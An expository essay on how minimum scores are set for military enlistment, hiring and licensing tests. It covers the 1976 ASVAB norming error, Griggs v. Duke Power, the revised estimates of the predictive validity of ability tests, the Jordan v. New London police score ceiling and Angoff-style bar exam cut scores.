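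In 1974 the Defense Department ordered all the services to adopt one test by September 1975. According to the ASVAB Working Group's *History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB)* (1980), written by the test's developers, Rear Admiral E. J. Carroll of the Navy asked for a delay until June 1976 so that the services could first check the test against success in their training schools. The other services gave him little support, and the test came into use on 1 January 1976 without that check.

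The norming took place in October 1975. Recruits at Navy and Air Force training centres took the new test alongside an older test, and applicants at 29 entrance stations took it alongside a different older test. The final samples for the two versions that applicants would sit contained only 530 and 460 people. The analysts worked under severe time pressure because the data arrived late.

The developers never settled on a single cause of the error. One possibility they considered was that examiners had stopped the norming sessions too early. People who run out of time get fewer answers right, so the table would have matched a modest number of right answers to too high a rank, which would have benefited later applicants who had the full time.

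*Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted* (Boyer, 1981), a master's thesis by a naval officer, compares the original percentiles with the corrected ones. An applicant with 31 right answers got the 30th percentile instead of the 17th, and one with 38 got the 48th instead of the 29th. The two tables nearly match at the very bottom, where 24 right answers gave the 11th percentile in one and the 10th in the other.

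The error therefore had little effect on the legal bar on Category V and mainly affected the higher minimums. The Navy, for example, required men with a diploma or an equivalent certificate to score at the 17th percentile, and men with neither to score at the 31st. Boyer studied 12,781 men who joined the Navy between July and September 1977. At the time, 3.1 percent of them appeared to belong to Categories IV and V, but the corrected figure was 24.9 percent.

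Estimates of the total number of wrongly admitted recruits vary. The National Research Council's *Modeling Cost and Performance for Military Enlistment* (1994) gives about 250,000 for all the services. CNA, whose analyst exposed the error, gives about 360,000 in *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*, and Warne gives 423,590. The estimates probably differ because they apply different minimum scores, which varied by service. Angrist cites an estimate that 25.6 percent of the men who enlisted between 1976 and 1980, and 41 percent of the Black men, would not have qualified under traditional standards.

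### Four years to find the error

In April 1976 the developers noticed that more recruits than before were scoring in Categories I and II, and they suspected either bad norms or leaked questions. In July a Marine Corps study of 3,300 recruits concluded that the table gave scores that were too high across the whole range.

In September they corrected only the upper part of the table. The lower part seemed sound to them because the share of recruits in Categories III and IV had stayed the same or fallen. But those figures came from the table they were checking. An inflated table reports some Category IV recruits as Category III, which would lower the official number of Category IV recruits.

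A note of a telephone call that July listed raw scores "that would probably be acceptable to Army policy maker", which suggests that the need for recruits may have affected the decision. However, the group had not adopted the scores on the list, and the Army's representative denied in 1980 that the need for recruits had affected the decision. His denial is weak evidence either way, because he also signed the group's history.

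According to CNA, General Robert Barrow, who was in charge of Marine recruit training, told the analyst Bill Sims that test scores indicated the brightest intakes ever, but his drill instructors found the recruits "really slow". The instructors judged recruits by what the training demanded, so their judgment did not depend on the percentiles being right. But they could not say how large the error was, or rule out that they were remembering earlier recruits too fondly.

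Sims answered that question in 1979 by having Marine recruits take both the new test and an older AFQT, half of them in each order. He found that the table greatly inflated low scores, by 15 to 17 percentile points according to CNA. The Working Group thought the result was too large to accept without repeating the study, so the Army tested about 10,500 applicants and the Educational Testing Service, a private testing organization, tested high-school students. Testing students was useful because some recruiters had been coaching applicants, which could also have inflated scores. The Pentagon told Congress about the inflated scores in early 1980, and that October it introduced a correct table and new versions of the test.

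The correction reduced enlistment more in some groups than in others. Angrist matched the records of applicants and recruits from 1976 to 1982, and used the change of table as a natural experiment. For every 1,000 applicants disqualified, enlistments fell by about 477 among white applicants and about 575 among nonwhite applicants. The drop was larger among nonwhite applicants because those who qualified were more likely to enlist.

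An employer who uses raw scores would still face some of this danger. If the ambulance station bought a new test, it would have to work out which new score matched its old 24. But it could check its answer by seeing whether the people it hired kept up with the calls. Carroll had asked for a similar check.

### How the wrongly admitted recruits did

The error let researchers study how people the services would normally turn away perform. With a correct table, 1,581 men in Boyer's sample would have failed the Navy's standards and 11,200 would have passed. The comparison below covers about their first 33 months. "A-School" is the Navy's job training after basic training.

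| | Eligible | Admitted by error |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates still serving | 79% | 75% |
| Graduates who completed A-School | 57% | 19% |
| Men without a diploma or certificate still serving | 55% | 51% |
| The same men who completed A-School | 29% | 14% |

The diploma was far more useful than the test for predicting who would stay. Overall, about 71 percent of the eligible men were still serving, against about 57 percent of the wrongly admitted men (leaving out a few with unusual schooling). But the gap was only four points among men with diplomas, and also four among men with neither a diploma nor an equivalent certificate. It was 25 points among certificate holders, but only 12 of the wrongly admitted men held a certificate. Most of the overall gap arises because about three quarters of the wrongly admitted men had neither qualification, compared with a quarter of the eligible men.

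The test predicted training better, though the figures exaggerate this because they include men who never went to A-School, and so combine classroom failure with the Navy's decisions about whom to send. The wrongly admitted men also rose through the ranks more slowly. Only 89 of the 1,581 met Boyer's standard for overall success, which was to stay in, complete A-School and reach the fourth pay grade.

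Of the 87 men whose corrected scores put them in Category V, 30 percent succeeded on all three measures, compared with 3 percent of the wrongly admitted men between the 21st and 30th percentiles. This result is hard to believe. Boyer warns that the group is small. The raw scores may also be wrong. In Boyer's table, 23 or fewer right answers put a man in Category V under either set of norms, but the Navy had originally recorded only 13 men in that category.

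Boyer concluded that the Navy should not lower its standards as long as it could find enough recruits. This is reasonable advice about whom to prefer, but it is weaker as evidence for a particular minimum. The study covers only the Navy's recruits from one summer, and staying in the Navy or being promoted is only loosely related to how well a man does his work.

### The men of Project 100,000

A decade earlier the services had admitted low scorers on purpose. In 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced Project 100,000, which he hoped would give poor young men the skills to escape poverty. It brought in 341,127 men by the end of 1971. About nine in ten entered under lowered test standards, and the rest under relaxed medical standards. Most of the men admitted under the lowered test standards scored between the 10th and 15th percentiles. The table gives Warne's figures for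 all the services combined, and most of these figures come from the project's first years.

| | Project 100,000 | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Passed job training | 90% | 96% |
| Minor punishment | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| Court-martial | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Fourth pay grade or above after 19–24 months | 66.7% | 81.6% |

Early discharge was also more common, ranging from 3.7 to 11.1 percent across the services through June 1969, compared with 2.0 to 4.4 percent in the comparison group. But most of the men did what the services asked of them, which does not fit a strict reading of the minimum as the score below which people cannot serve.

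However, the services had made it easier for the men to succeed. They mostly gave them low-skill jobs, and sent some to reading classes or let them repeat parts of their training. When the Navy tried training 30 of them, with IQs between 85 and 90, in a series of courses on repairing aircraft frames, more than 85 percent had to repeat each of the last two courses. Six failed the final course despite extra teaching, when the usual failure rate was 1.2 percent. On some measures of knowledge, the 30 men were more than two standard deviations behind ordinary trainees, but in practical tasks such as metalworking, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant.

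So the same men could be able enough for one job but not for another, like the applicant who can sort parcels but not dispatch ambulances. A single minimum for the whole military cannot account for this. The services partly deal with it by also setting minimum scores for particular jobs, using other combinations of the ASVAB tests.

Experience closed some of the gaps. An Army study compared soldiers working as tank crewmen, repairmen, supply specialists and cooks. Right after training, men in Categories I to III did better on practical tasks than low scorers in all four jobs. The low scorers caught up after five years or more among tank crewmen and cooks, but never did among repairmen and supply specialists. They didn't catch up in job knowledge in any of the jobs, which could matter when something unusual happened. Supervisors still rated most soldiers in every group as satisfactory.

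The study compared soldiers with different lengths of service at one time rather than following the same soldiers over time, so the experienced group may have been missing weak performers who had already left. The researchers thought this was unlikely to explain the result. Catching up after five years was also of little use to the Army, which expected most of these men to serve two years at most and let only 32 percent of them re-enlist.

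At midlife, 16 percent of the project's veterans were unemployed, compared with 3 percent of similar men who had never served. The study that reported these figures could not establish that military service caused the difference, and half the veterans said that their service had helped them. Accusations that the project was a way of killing off the poor go well beyond the evidence, but Warne finds the records too limited to settle whether its men died at a higher rate than other soldiers.

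### Testing the work itself

After 1980 Congress wanted to know whether the AFQT predicted anything important. The services had long checked their tests against grades in training schools. The AFQT and four other ASVAB composites had validity coefficients (correlations between test scores and later performance) of 0.55 to 0.60 for final grades in technical training. Researchers had adjusted these figures upward to account for low scorers who never got into the schools. At that level, test scores account for roughly a third of the variation in grades. The coefficients were lower for other measures of success.

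School grades are a doubtful substitute for measures of job performance, because much of a military course consists of reading and written tests similar to the ASVAB. The aircraft trainees, for example, were far behind in knowledge but less clearly behind in metalworking. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), training results were no longer a credible defence of the test after the scoring error.

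The Defense Department therefore began the Job Performance Measurement Project in 1980. Specialists wrote hands-on tests for a sample of entry-level jobs. In these tests, serving personnel carried out parts of their actual work and examiners scored the results. More than 15,000 troops took part. The project compared other measures of performance with the hands-on tests, which it used as the benchmark. In its 1994 report, the National Research Council, which had advised the project for a decade, called the ASVAB a "reasonably valid predictor" of performance in such jobs.

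This settled one argument in the test's favour, since recruits who score higher do tend to do the work better, but it could not show where to set the minimum. If performance rises steadily with test scores, every increase in the minimum brings somewhat better soldiers, and no score separates the capable from the incapable. David Armor and Charles Roll, writing in the same volume, recalled that the services' unofficial justification for seeking high scorers had been "the more quality the better".

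### Paying for higher scores

In the project's second phase, economists replaced that slogan with a two-part model that accounted for the higher cost of attracting high scorers. One part estimated how job performance rises with the quality of recruits, and the other estimated how their quality affects the cost of recruiting them, training them and replacing those who leave. Officials could set a performance goal and use the model to look for the cheapest mix of recruits that would meet it. They could also estimate how a recruiting target would change if Congress cut the budget by 10 percent or the force shrank by a fifth. Until then, the National Research Council wrote, the services had set their standards largely by judgment and negotiation.

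Attrition shows how such a model works. The National Academies' *Assessing Fitness for Military Enlistment* (2006) calculates that a force which loses 20 percent of its recruits must train 125 to fill 100 posts, and one which loses 40 percent must train 167:

recruits needed = posts / (1 − share who leave)

By the same formula and Boyer's figures, the Navy would need to take in 127 eligible graduates, 133 wrongly admitted graduates, or 182 eligible men without a diploma to have 100 men still serving after 33 months. If retention were all that mattered, the Navy should have preferred the wrongly admitted graduates to the eligible men without a diploma. But job performance also matters, and the evidence on that came from the hands-on tests.

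The targets this method produces are still percentiles. The services define a high-quality recruit as a high-school graduate who scores at or above the 50th percentile. But the choice of target now depends on how much performance the country wants and what it will pay, so the target can change even if the jobs and applicants stay the same. By 1993 the Cold War had ended, the services needed fewer people and recruits' scores were at a record high. Armor and Roll suggested that the question had become "how much quality is too much?"

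### Preparatory courses for low scorers

Congress tightened the limits again in December 2023 by cutting the normal cap on Category IV from 20 percent of a service's recruits to 4 percent. PolicyRisk's copy of a later release of the Code contains the same limits. The defence news site 19FortyFive reports that the Pentagon's Inspector General has found that the Army and the Navy exceeded the legal limit.

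The 2023 act also requires a service to set up a preparatory course if more than 10 percent of its new recruits in a year come from Category IV. Every recruit below the 31st percentile must then take the course before basic training. To move on, recruits have to raise their scores by at least 10 points or get out of Category IV. The service discharges anyone who has not made meaningful progress within 90 days of enlisting. These rules expire on 30 September 2028.

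A gain of 10 percentile points is an odd unit for measuring learning, because it doesn't match a fixed number of extra right answers. On the 1970s test, with Boyer's corrected percentiles, moving from the 13th to the 23rd took eight more right answers, while moving from the 25th to the 35th took five. A recruit at the 25th could also finish the course by reaching the 31st, which took only three more. The weakest recruits therefore have to improve the most. A recruit who goes from the 13th to the 23rd passes the course even though he is still in Category IV.

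The larger uncertainty is whether raising recruits' scores improves their work. During Project 100,000, more than 80 percent of the men in military reading classes reached the target of a fifth- or sixth-grade level, but the classes produced few lasting benefits on the job. Today's courses may do better, particularly if they teach reading and arithmetic that recruits go on to use. A course that taught only test technique would raise recruits' percentiles without improving their ability, repeating the mistake of the 1976 table. Congress requires any service that runs a course to report how many recruits graduate, how far their scores rise and whether the service thinks the course is effective, but does not specifically require it to find out how graduates later perform in their jobs.

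## Hiring tests and the police applicant who scored too high

A civilian employer in the United States may have to show that a hiring test is related to the job, whereas Congress doesn't require the Army to show that its preparatory courses produce better soldiers. The rule for civilian employers comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the station had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments.

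Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, took effect on 2 July 1965. On the same day Duke Power began to require new employees outside the Labor Department to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. In September it let existing employees without a diploma transfer to the better departments if they passed the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a short test of general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test.

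The company set its minimum by comparison with other people, putting the cut scores near the national median for high-school graduates. About half of all graduates would have failed, so the tests were stricter than the diploma they could replace. Nobody at the company had studied whether people who scored below the median did the work badly. A vice-president testified that the company thought the requirements would improve the general quality of its workforce. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule and had never taken the tests continued to do the work satisfactorily and win promotions.

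The requirements shut out far more Black workers than white ones. In North Carolina, 34 percent of white men had finished high school in 1960, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, found that 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. The justices attributed the gap to the inferior segregated schools Black workers had attended.

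Thirteen of the station's Black employees sued, and the Court ruled for them unanimously. The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not intend the requirements to discriminate. The justices held that a test that excludes Black workers and has no demonstrated relation to the job is illegal even if the employer had good intentions. They wrote that an employer's tests must "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract".

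The ruling still allows employers to use a general intelligence test if it is demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance. The justices left open whether employers may also test for jobs that a worker might later be promoted to. An employer has to justify a test only when it excludes one protected group more than another.

### What an employer must show now

Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes three stages in a case that reaches trial. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that causes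 a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

If the ambulance station's minimum of 24 excluded more women than men, for instance, the station could produce its records of who kept up with the calls. Employers have had some freedom in how they prove the connection. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that even an employer who uses standardized tests does not need a formal study showing that scores predict performance. But at that time the worker had the burden of persuading the court, and in 1991 Congress moved that burden to the employer.

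Federal enforcement has changed sharply since 2025. President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact liability (liability for unequal results without proof of intent). According to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott to the EEOC's chair, the agency announced in September 2025 that it would end its investigations of such complaints because of the order. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on hiring tests were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to make decisions by race. The office would presume that aptitude tests are job-related and hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. The Justice Department told businesses that they need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful for a valid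 business purpose.

The guidelines date from 1978 and explain how to validate a test. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the EEOC sent a rule to the White House for review on 16 October 2026. The rule would withdraw most of the guidelines, and the agency expected it to take effect in January 2027.

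Title VII remains in force. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue, according to Legal 500's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal History Guidance* (2026) and the National Law Review. Fourteen state attorneys general have said they consider disparate-impact liability enforceable, and Illinois employment law will include it from June 2027. Former EEOC leaders object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

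An employer whose test produces a disparity therefore still has to connect the test to the job if somebody sues, but a federal agency is much less likely to sue. If the courts adopted the new reading, the connection could be very loose. The vice-president's belief that tests would improve the workforce might have been enough to justify Duke Power's tests, although the company's choice of date might have persuaded a judge that it meant to discriminate.

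### The case for a general test

Many psychologists think *Griggs* was wrong to contrast measuring a person for the job with measuring a person "in the abstract", because an employer can learn a good deal from the abstract measure about how the person will do the job. If general mental ability, which most mental tests draw on, predicts performance in nearly every job, then a test of it is job-related for nearly every job, and an employer need not study each one separately.

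The best-known figure for this argument comes from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), which summarized 85 years of research. They put the validity coefficient of general ability tests at 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, which made up most jobs in the American economy. The coefficient was 0.23 for completely unskilled work and 0.58 for professional and managerial work.

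Linda Gottfredson offered an explanation for that slope in *Why g Matters* (1997). In her account, jobs are intellectually harder when they are more complex, meaning that workers have to learn more, face new or ambiguous problems more often, and work out more of the solutions for themselves. Very different occupations share these demands. A nurse and an electrician need different knowledge, but both have to notice that something is wrong and reason about the cause. General ability therefore matters in both jobs, and matters more as the work becomes less routine.

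Gottfredson's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an IQ-type test measures only skill at puzzles. Its strength depends on how strongly test scores correlate with job performance, and psychologists have recently lowered their estimates of that correlation.

### From 0.51 to 0.31

The 0.51 figure started as an average correlation of 0.28 for jobs of medium complexity. Hunter had found that average by analysing 515 studies in which the US Employment Service compared workers' scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery with their supervisors' ratings.

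Hunter made two corrections. Supervisors' ratings are noisy, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and noise hides part of any real relation between ability and performance. To correct for this, researchers divide by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which Hunter took to be 0.60:

0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36

The other correction was for range restriction. Suppose the ambulance station hired only people who scored 24 or more. Its dispatchers would have similar scores, so the test would seem to explain little about who did well, even if it was very good at telling strong applicants from hopeless ones. The remedy is to adjust the correlation upwards according to how much wider the spread of scores was among applicants than among the people hired. Hunter's adjustment raised the figure by 42 percent:

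0.36 × 1.42 = 0.51

But Hunter had no scores for applicants. He used the spread of scores among workers from all the jobs combined as a stand-in, which implied that the spread within a typical job was only 0.67 of the spread among its applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that this was implausible. The employers in these studies had not used the test to hire anyone, and in about 80 percent of the studies the researchers tested people who already worked there and had been hired some other way, perhaps through an interview. Hiring by interview narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that people who interview well also test well.

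The effect is surprisingly small. If interview results correlated with test scores at 0.5, and the firm hired the best three applicants in ten, the spread of test scores would shrink only to 0.90 of its original size. To shrink it to 0.67, the firm would have to, for example, use a method that correlated with the test at 0.8 and reject 19 applicants out of 20. In 264 later studies of the same kind, the spread was 0.94 of its original size.

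Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the correction for range restriction, which alone brings 0.51 back to 0.36. They also included jobs of every level of complexity, the later American studies and two European reviews, and got an average of 0.31. So about a quarter of the fall from 0.51 to 0.31 comes from using different studies and jobs, not from Hunter's statistical mistake.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputed the advice to leave studies of existing employees uncorrected. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took the new figures as a reason to rethink how employers hire. A critic replied that it was too early to demote general ability, partly because the new average does not account for differences in job complexity.

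The complexity objection is fair, because an average over all jobs is a poor guide for a hospital hiring surgeons. Gottfredson's argument implies that it will be too low for them. The old figures of 0.23 and 0.58 are probably both too high, since they include the disputed correction, but the difference between them may well be real. The objection about range restriction makes less difference to the result. Without a correction, 0.31 is an underestimate if firms had screened at all for ability, as Sackett and colleagues accept. They calculate that the most restriction they find plausible would raise it to 0.34, or to 0.36 if supervisors' ratings are also less reliable than they assumed. Raising it to 0.51 would require much harsher screening than most employers do.

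### What the coefficients mean for one applicant

A correlation is hard to picture, but under a normal model, in which test scores and job performance both follow the bell curve, it converts into a chance. For an applicant in the top half on the test, the chance of being in the top half on the job is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the validity coefficient and the arcsine is in radians. A useless test, with r = 0, gives 50 percent. At 0.51 the chance is 67 percent, and at 0.31 it is 60 percent. The same formula gives the chance that, of two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher score will be the better worker.

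So at a correlation of 0.31, 40 percent of the people in the bottom half on the test would be in the top half on the job. Duke Power's untested white employees did their work perfectly well, which one would expect even if the Wonderlic predicted performance there as well as it does on average. An employer who fills hundreds of posts still gains from the test, because small improvements in the odds add up, but the score is weak evidence about an individual applicant.

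The table compares general ability tests with other ways of choosing workers. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same prepared questions, and in a work sample, applicants do part of the job. The last column gives the average score difference between white and Black test-takers, in standard deviations.

| Method | Coefficient in 1998 | Revised coefficient | Chance at the revised figure | Score gap |
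|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.54 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.67 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% | 0.49 |

The revised estimates still support the claim that general ability predicts performance in nearly all jobs. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the true coefficient exceeds 0.13 in about nine settings out of ten. But a coefficient of 0.13 is weak, and an employer can no longer assume that a general test will predict performance better than a method built around the job.

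The revision matters in court too, because a worker can win by naming an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. Suppose an employer passes everyone who scores above the white median, so that 50 percent of white applicants pass. About 21 percent of Black applicants would pass a general ability test, where the gap is 0.79, and about 41 percent would pass a structured interview, where it is 0.23. Under the EEOC's "four-fifths rule", a group's selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of a disparity. The Black pass rate would be 43 percent of the white rate on the test, far below that threshold, and 82 percent on the interview, just above it. But an average over many studies wouldn't prove that interviews work as well as tests for a particular employer, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants plaintiffs to bring specific evidence that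 they do.

### McClelland's alternative

Long before anyone revised the numbers, the Harvard psychologist David McClelland argued in *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973) that intelligence tests predict school grades because they resemble schoolwork, and that the evidence connecting either test scores or grades to success at work was poor. He suspected that much of the apparent connection came from social class. Children from comfortable homes learn the vocabulary that tests reward and get the credentials and contacts that lead to good jobs.

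McClelland wanted employers to test applicants on samples of the work. A driving test does this, since the examiner watches the person drive. For police officers, he suggested following working officers around, listing what they do, and testing applicants on things from that list. He also wanted tests of broader competencies, such as communicating clearly and setting realistic goals. He thought it an advantage if people could improve their scores by practising, because they would be practising something useful.

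The main criticism of McClelland was that he had the facts wrong about general tests. In *A Reconsideration of Testing for Competence Rather Than for Intelligence* (1991), Gerald Barrett and Robert Depinet reviewed the research and concluded that ability tests do predict job performance, that social class does not account for the link, and that McClelland's supporters had not shown that competency measures predicted performance better.

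The revised figures still support Barrett and Depinet's claim that ability test scores are related to job performance, but they help McClelland's case on how those tests compare with tests of the job itself. Job knowledge tests now predict performance better than general ability tests, and work samples do about as well. Neither removes the gap between groups, however, and the gap on work samples is nearly as large as on ability tests. The figures also don't reflect a practical difficulty with work samples, which suit people who already know the work, such as welders or typists. A police department mostly hires people who have never been police officers, and it needs to know how well they will learn.

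### Robert Jordan's 33

In March 1996, Robert Jordan and 500 other people took a written screening test for police jobs in southeastern Connecticut, according to *Jordan v. City of New London* (2000), the Second Circuit appeals court ruling that ended his case. The test included the Wonderlic, which Duke Power had used three decades earlier. Jordan scored 33, above the median for every occupation listed in the publisher's manual. The median for patrol officers was 21.

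New London interviewed only applicants who had scored between 20 and 27. When Jordan asked why nobody had called him, Keith Harrigan, an assistant city manager, told him that he "didn't fit the profile". Jordan was 46 and suspected age discrimination, so he complained to a state commission. The city then said that his score was too high and that overqualified officers get bored and leave. ABC News' *Court OKs Barring High IQs for Cops* equates a score of 33 with an IQ of 125, and the national police average of 21 to 22 with an IQ of 104. On that scale, the city's range corresponds to IQs of roughly 101 to 114.

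Jordan couldn't use the rule in *Griggs*, because Title VII doesn't protect high scorers as a group. He argued instead that the city had denied him equal protection of the laws. When a rule involves neither race nor a fundamental right, courts ask only whether an official could rationally have believed in the reason for it. The test's publisher had warned in its manual that simply hiring the highest scorers could be "self-defeating", and the council that ran the screening had sent a similar letter. The Second Circuit held that these warnings were enough. Jordan had offered some evidence that high scorers are no less satisfied with their jobs, but the judges found that the city didn't have to be correct as long as it was rational. They also marked the order as having no value as precedent.

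So the court did not find that clever people make bad police officers, or even that they leave early. Jordan argued that intelligence was unrelated to how long people stay, according to MEL Magazine.

### Does the turnover argument justify a ceiling?

The city has reason to worry about turnover, since training an officer is expensive and a department that loses him after a year has wasted most of the money. But even if high scorers do leave sooner, that isn't enough to justify turning them away, because they may also be better officers while they stay.

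Suppose training costs as much as an average officer's work is worth in a year, and an average officer stays for ten years. Count the value of a year's average work as 1. If an officer's work is worth v a year and he stays for T years, his net value to the department is

v − 1/T

per year. For the average officer this is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. A high scorer whose work is 5 percent better matches that if 1.05 − 1/T = 0.90, which gives T = 6.7 years. He could leave more than three years early and the department would lose nothing by hiring him. If he left after two years his net value would be only 0.55, and the city would be right to avoid him. These numbers are invented, but the city would have needed real ones to know whether its ceiling saved money, and the court didn't require any.

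A score would also be a crude way of predicting who will quit. If scores correlated with early departure at 0.10, an applicant in the top half on the test would have a 53 percent chance of being in the half who leave earlier. An interviewer could have asked Jordan why a 46-year-old college graduate wanted to join the police, and looked at how long he had kept his previous jobs. That would have been better evidence than his score, but the city refused to interview him because of the score. The ceiling did reduce the number of applications, which helps when there are 500. It helps much less when a department can't fill its posts, and Langworthy (2003) notes that some American police departments couldn't.

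The lower limit of 20 is easier to defend. Police officers have to learn law and write reports that will stand up in court, so some minimum of ability makes sense, even if 20 may not be the right one. Both limits are scores on the same test, but the lower one is a judgment about whether an applicant can do the work, and the upper one is a guess about whether he will want to keep doing it.

A job-relative standard of intelligence can fit Jordan's case if it covers only the mental demands of the work and leaves patience, honesty and the wish to stay as separate questions for the employer. Jordan then passes easily, and New London rejected him for a reason that had little to do with ability. If intelligence instead meant overall fitness for the job, and the city was right about boredom, then his extra correct answers made him less intelligent as a prospective police officer. Hardly anybody would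 describe him that way. It is more natural to say that he was intelligent enough for the work and that the city expected him to leave it.

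## The bar examination: one score, a pass and several ranks

A licensing body has no fixed number of posts to fill with its best candidates, as a police department does, so it has to decide how much ability is enough and pass or fail each person. Most American lawyers have to pass a bar examination. The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* reports that 41 jurisdictions (mostly states, plus a few others such as the District of Columbia) gave the same exam in 2025. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit, writes the exam. The maximum score is 400, and half of the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions, 30 percent from six essays and 20 percent from two longer practical tasks. Each jurisdiction chooses its own cut score.

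### Picturing someone barely competent

The best-known way to set a cut score began as a footnote. In 1971 the testing specialist William Angoff described a procedure for choosing a pass mark and mentioned a slight variation on it, which testers then adopted as the Angoff method. Cizek, in *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), a teaching guide, explains how it works:

1. The examiners gather a panel of people who know the work.
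2. The panel agrees on what a person who is only just competent is like.
3. Each judge estimates, question by question, the chance that such a person would answer correctly.
4. Each judge's estimates are added up, and the average of the totals is the recommended cut score.

Suppose a test has five questions, and a judge thinks that a barely competent person would have a 0.9 chance of getting the first one right, and chances of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on the others:

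0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 3.1

The judge expects a barely competent person to get 3.1 of the 5 questions right. Nobody can score 3.1, so the examiners have to round. Cizek rounds up, because a candidate with 3 right answers hasn't reached 3.1. But if the judge's estimates are correct, and success on one question doesn't affect success on another, a barely competent person has a 73 percent chance of getting 3 or more right and only a 36 percent chance of getting 4 or more. Rounding matters much less on a test of 200 questions, but a person exactly at the minimum would still fail about half the time.

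Judges also disagree. In Cizek's illustration, 13 judges rated ten questions. On their first ratings, the most lenient judge would have required 6 right answers and the strictest 9. A second round of ratings brought them closer, and the panel's average came to 73.8 percent, so passing required 8 right answers out of 10. Before the second round, examiners often show the judges how many test-takers got each question right. This keeps the judges from expecting too much, but some specialists object that it makes the standard depend on how other people did.

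A more basic worry is that judges may not be able to imagine a barely competent person, or keep the same person in mind through a whole test. A 1993 report on American school testing, which Robert Glaser helped to write, called the method "fundamentally flawed" partly for this reason. Cizek replied that few researchers had tested the claim.

The contrasting-groups method instead uses real people, whom supervisors or teachers sort into competent and not competent. Everyone takes the test, and the examiners look for the score at which half the test-takers are competent. The ambulance station did something similar when it watched who kept up with the calls. The method depends on the sorting being right and on who takes part, since a group with more competent people will produce a lower cut score. It is also harder to use for new lawyers, because most of them can't practise independently until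 they have passed.

NCBE used the Angoff method in May 2025 to prepare for the NextGen exam, which is replacing the current one. Schwartz (2025), who runs NCBE's testing research, describes a three-day workshop with 84 practising lawyers, judges, law teachers and admissions officials. They agreed that a minimally qualified candidate knows the core legal concepts, spots the significant issues in a case, does basic research and writes at a functional level. Such a candidate may still need guidance with complex analysis and professional judgment.

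The panel rated the multiple-choice questions in two rounds. For the written parts, each panelist read real answers without seeing the graders' marks and picked two that seemed just good enough. If those answers had received a 3 and a 4, the threshold for that question lay between the two marks.

On the last day the panelists said which pass marks they would find reasonable and what share of candidates they could accept failing. A failure rate depends on who takes the exam and has little to do with a lawyer's work, so the second question adds a comparison among candidates to a procedure based on the job. Schwartz describes the answers as guardrails and says that the exam has no predetermined pass rate. The results agreed with those of the other two methods, so in this case the check apparently changed little.

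### Glass's objection and Popham's reply

In 1978 Glass turned his earlier argument that every minimum score is arbitrary into a journal article that started a fierce dispute. His most striking evidence was an experiment by Barbara Andrews and James Hecht, in which eight judges set the pass mark for a 180-question professional exam by two methods. Both methods relied on imagining a borderline candidate. Sorting the questions by difficulty and relevance gave a pass mark of 69 percent, while crossing out the answers that a borderline candidate would recognize as wrong gave 46 percent.

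Glass estimated that 7 percent of candidates would pass by the first standard and 63 percent by the second. Both figures are rough because he had to assume how hard the questions were, but the same judges did set pass marks 23 percentage points apart.

Glass also doubted that a minimum exists for judges to find. Whatever minimum typing speed an examiner sets for secretaries, some secretary manages with a slower one, and how many such exceptions to tolerate is a matter of choice. Toxicologists once looked for a "minimal lethal dose" of each poison, just enough to kill an animal of a given species, but gave up the idea because individual animals differ. Glass thought that licensing boards in practice set their pass marks by supply and demand for workers. He wanted educators to stop judging whether performance was good enough and ask only whether it was getting better or worse.

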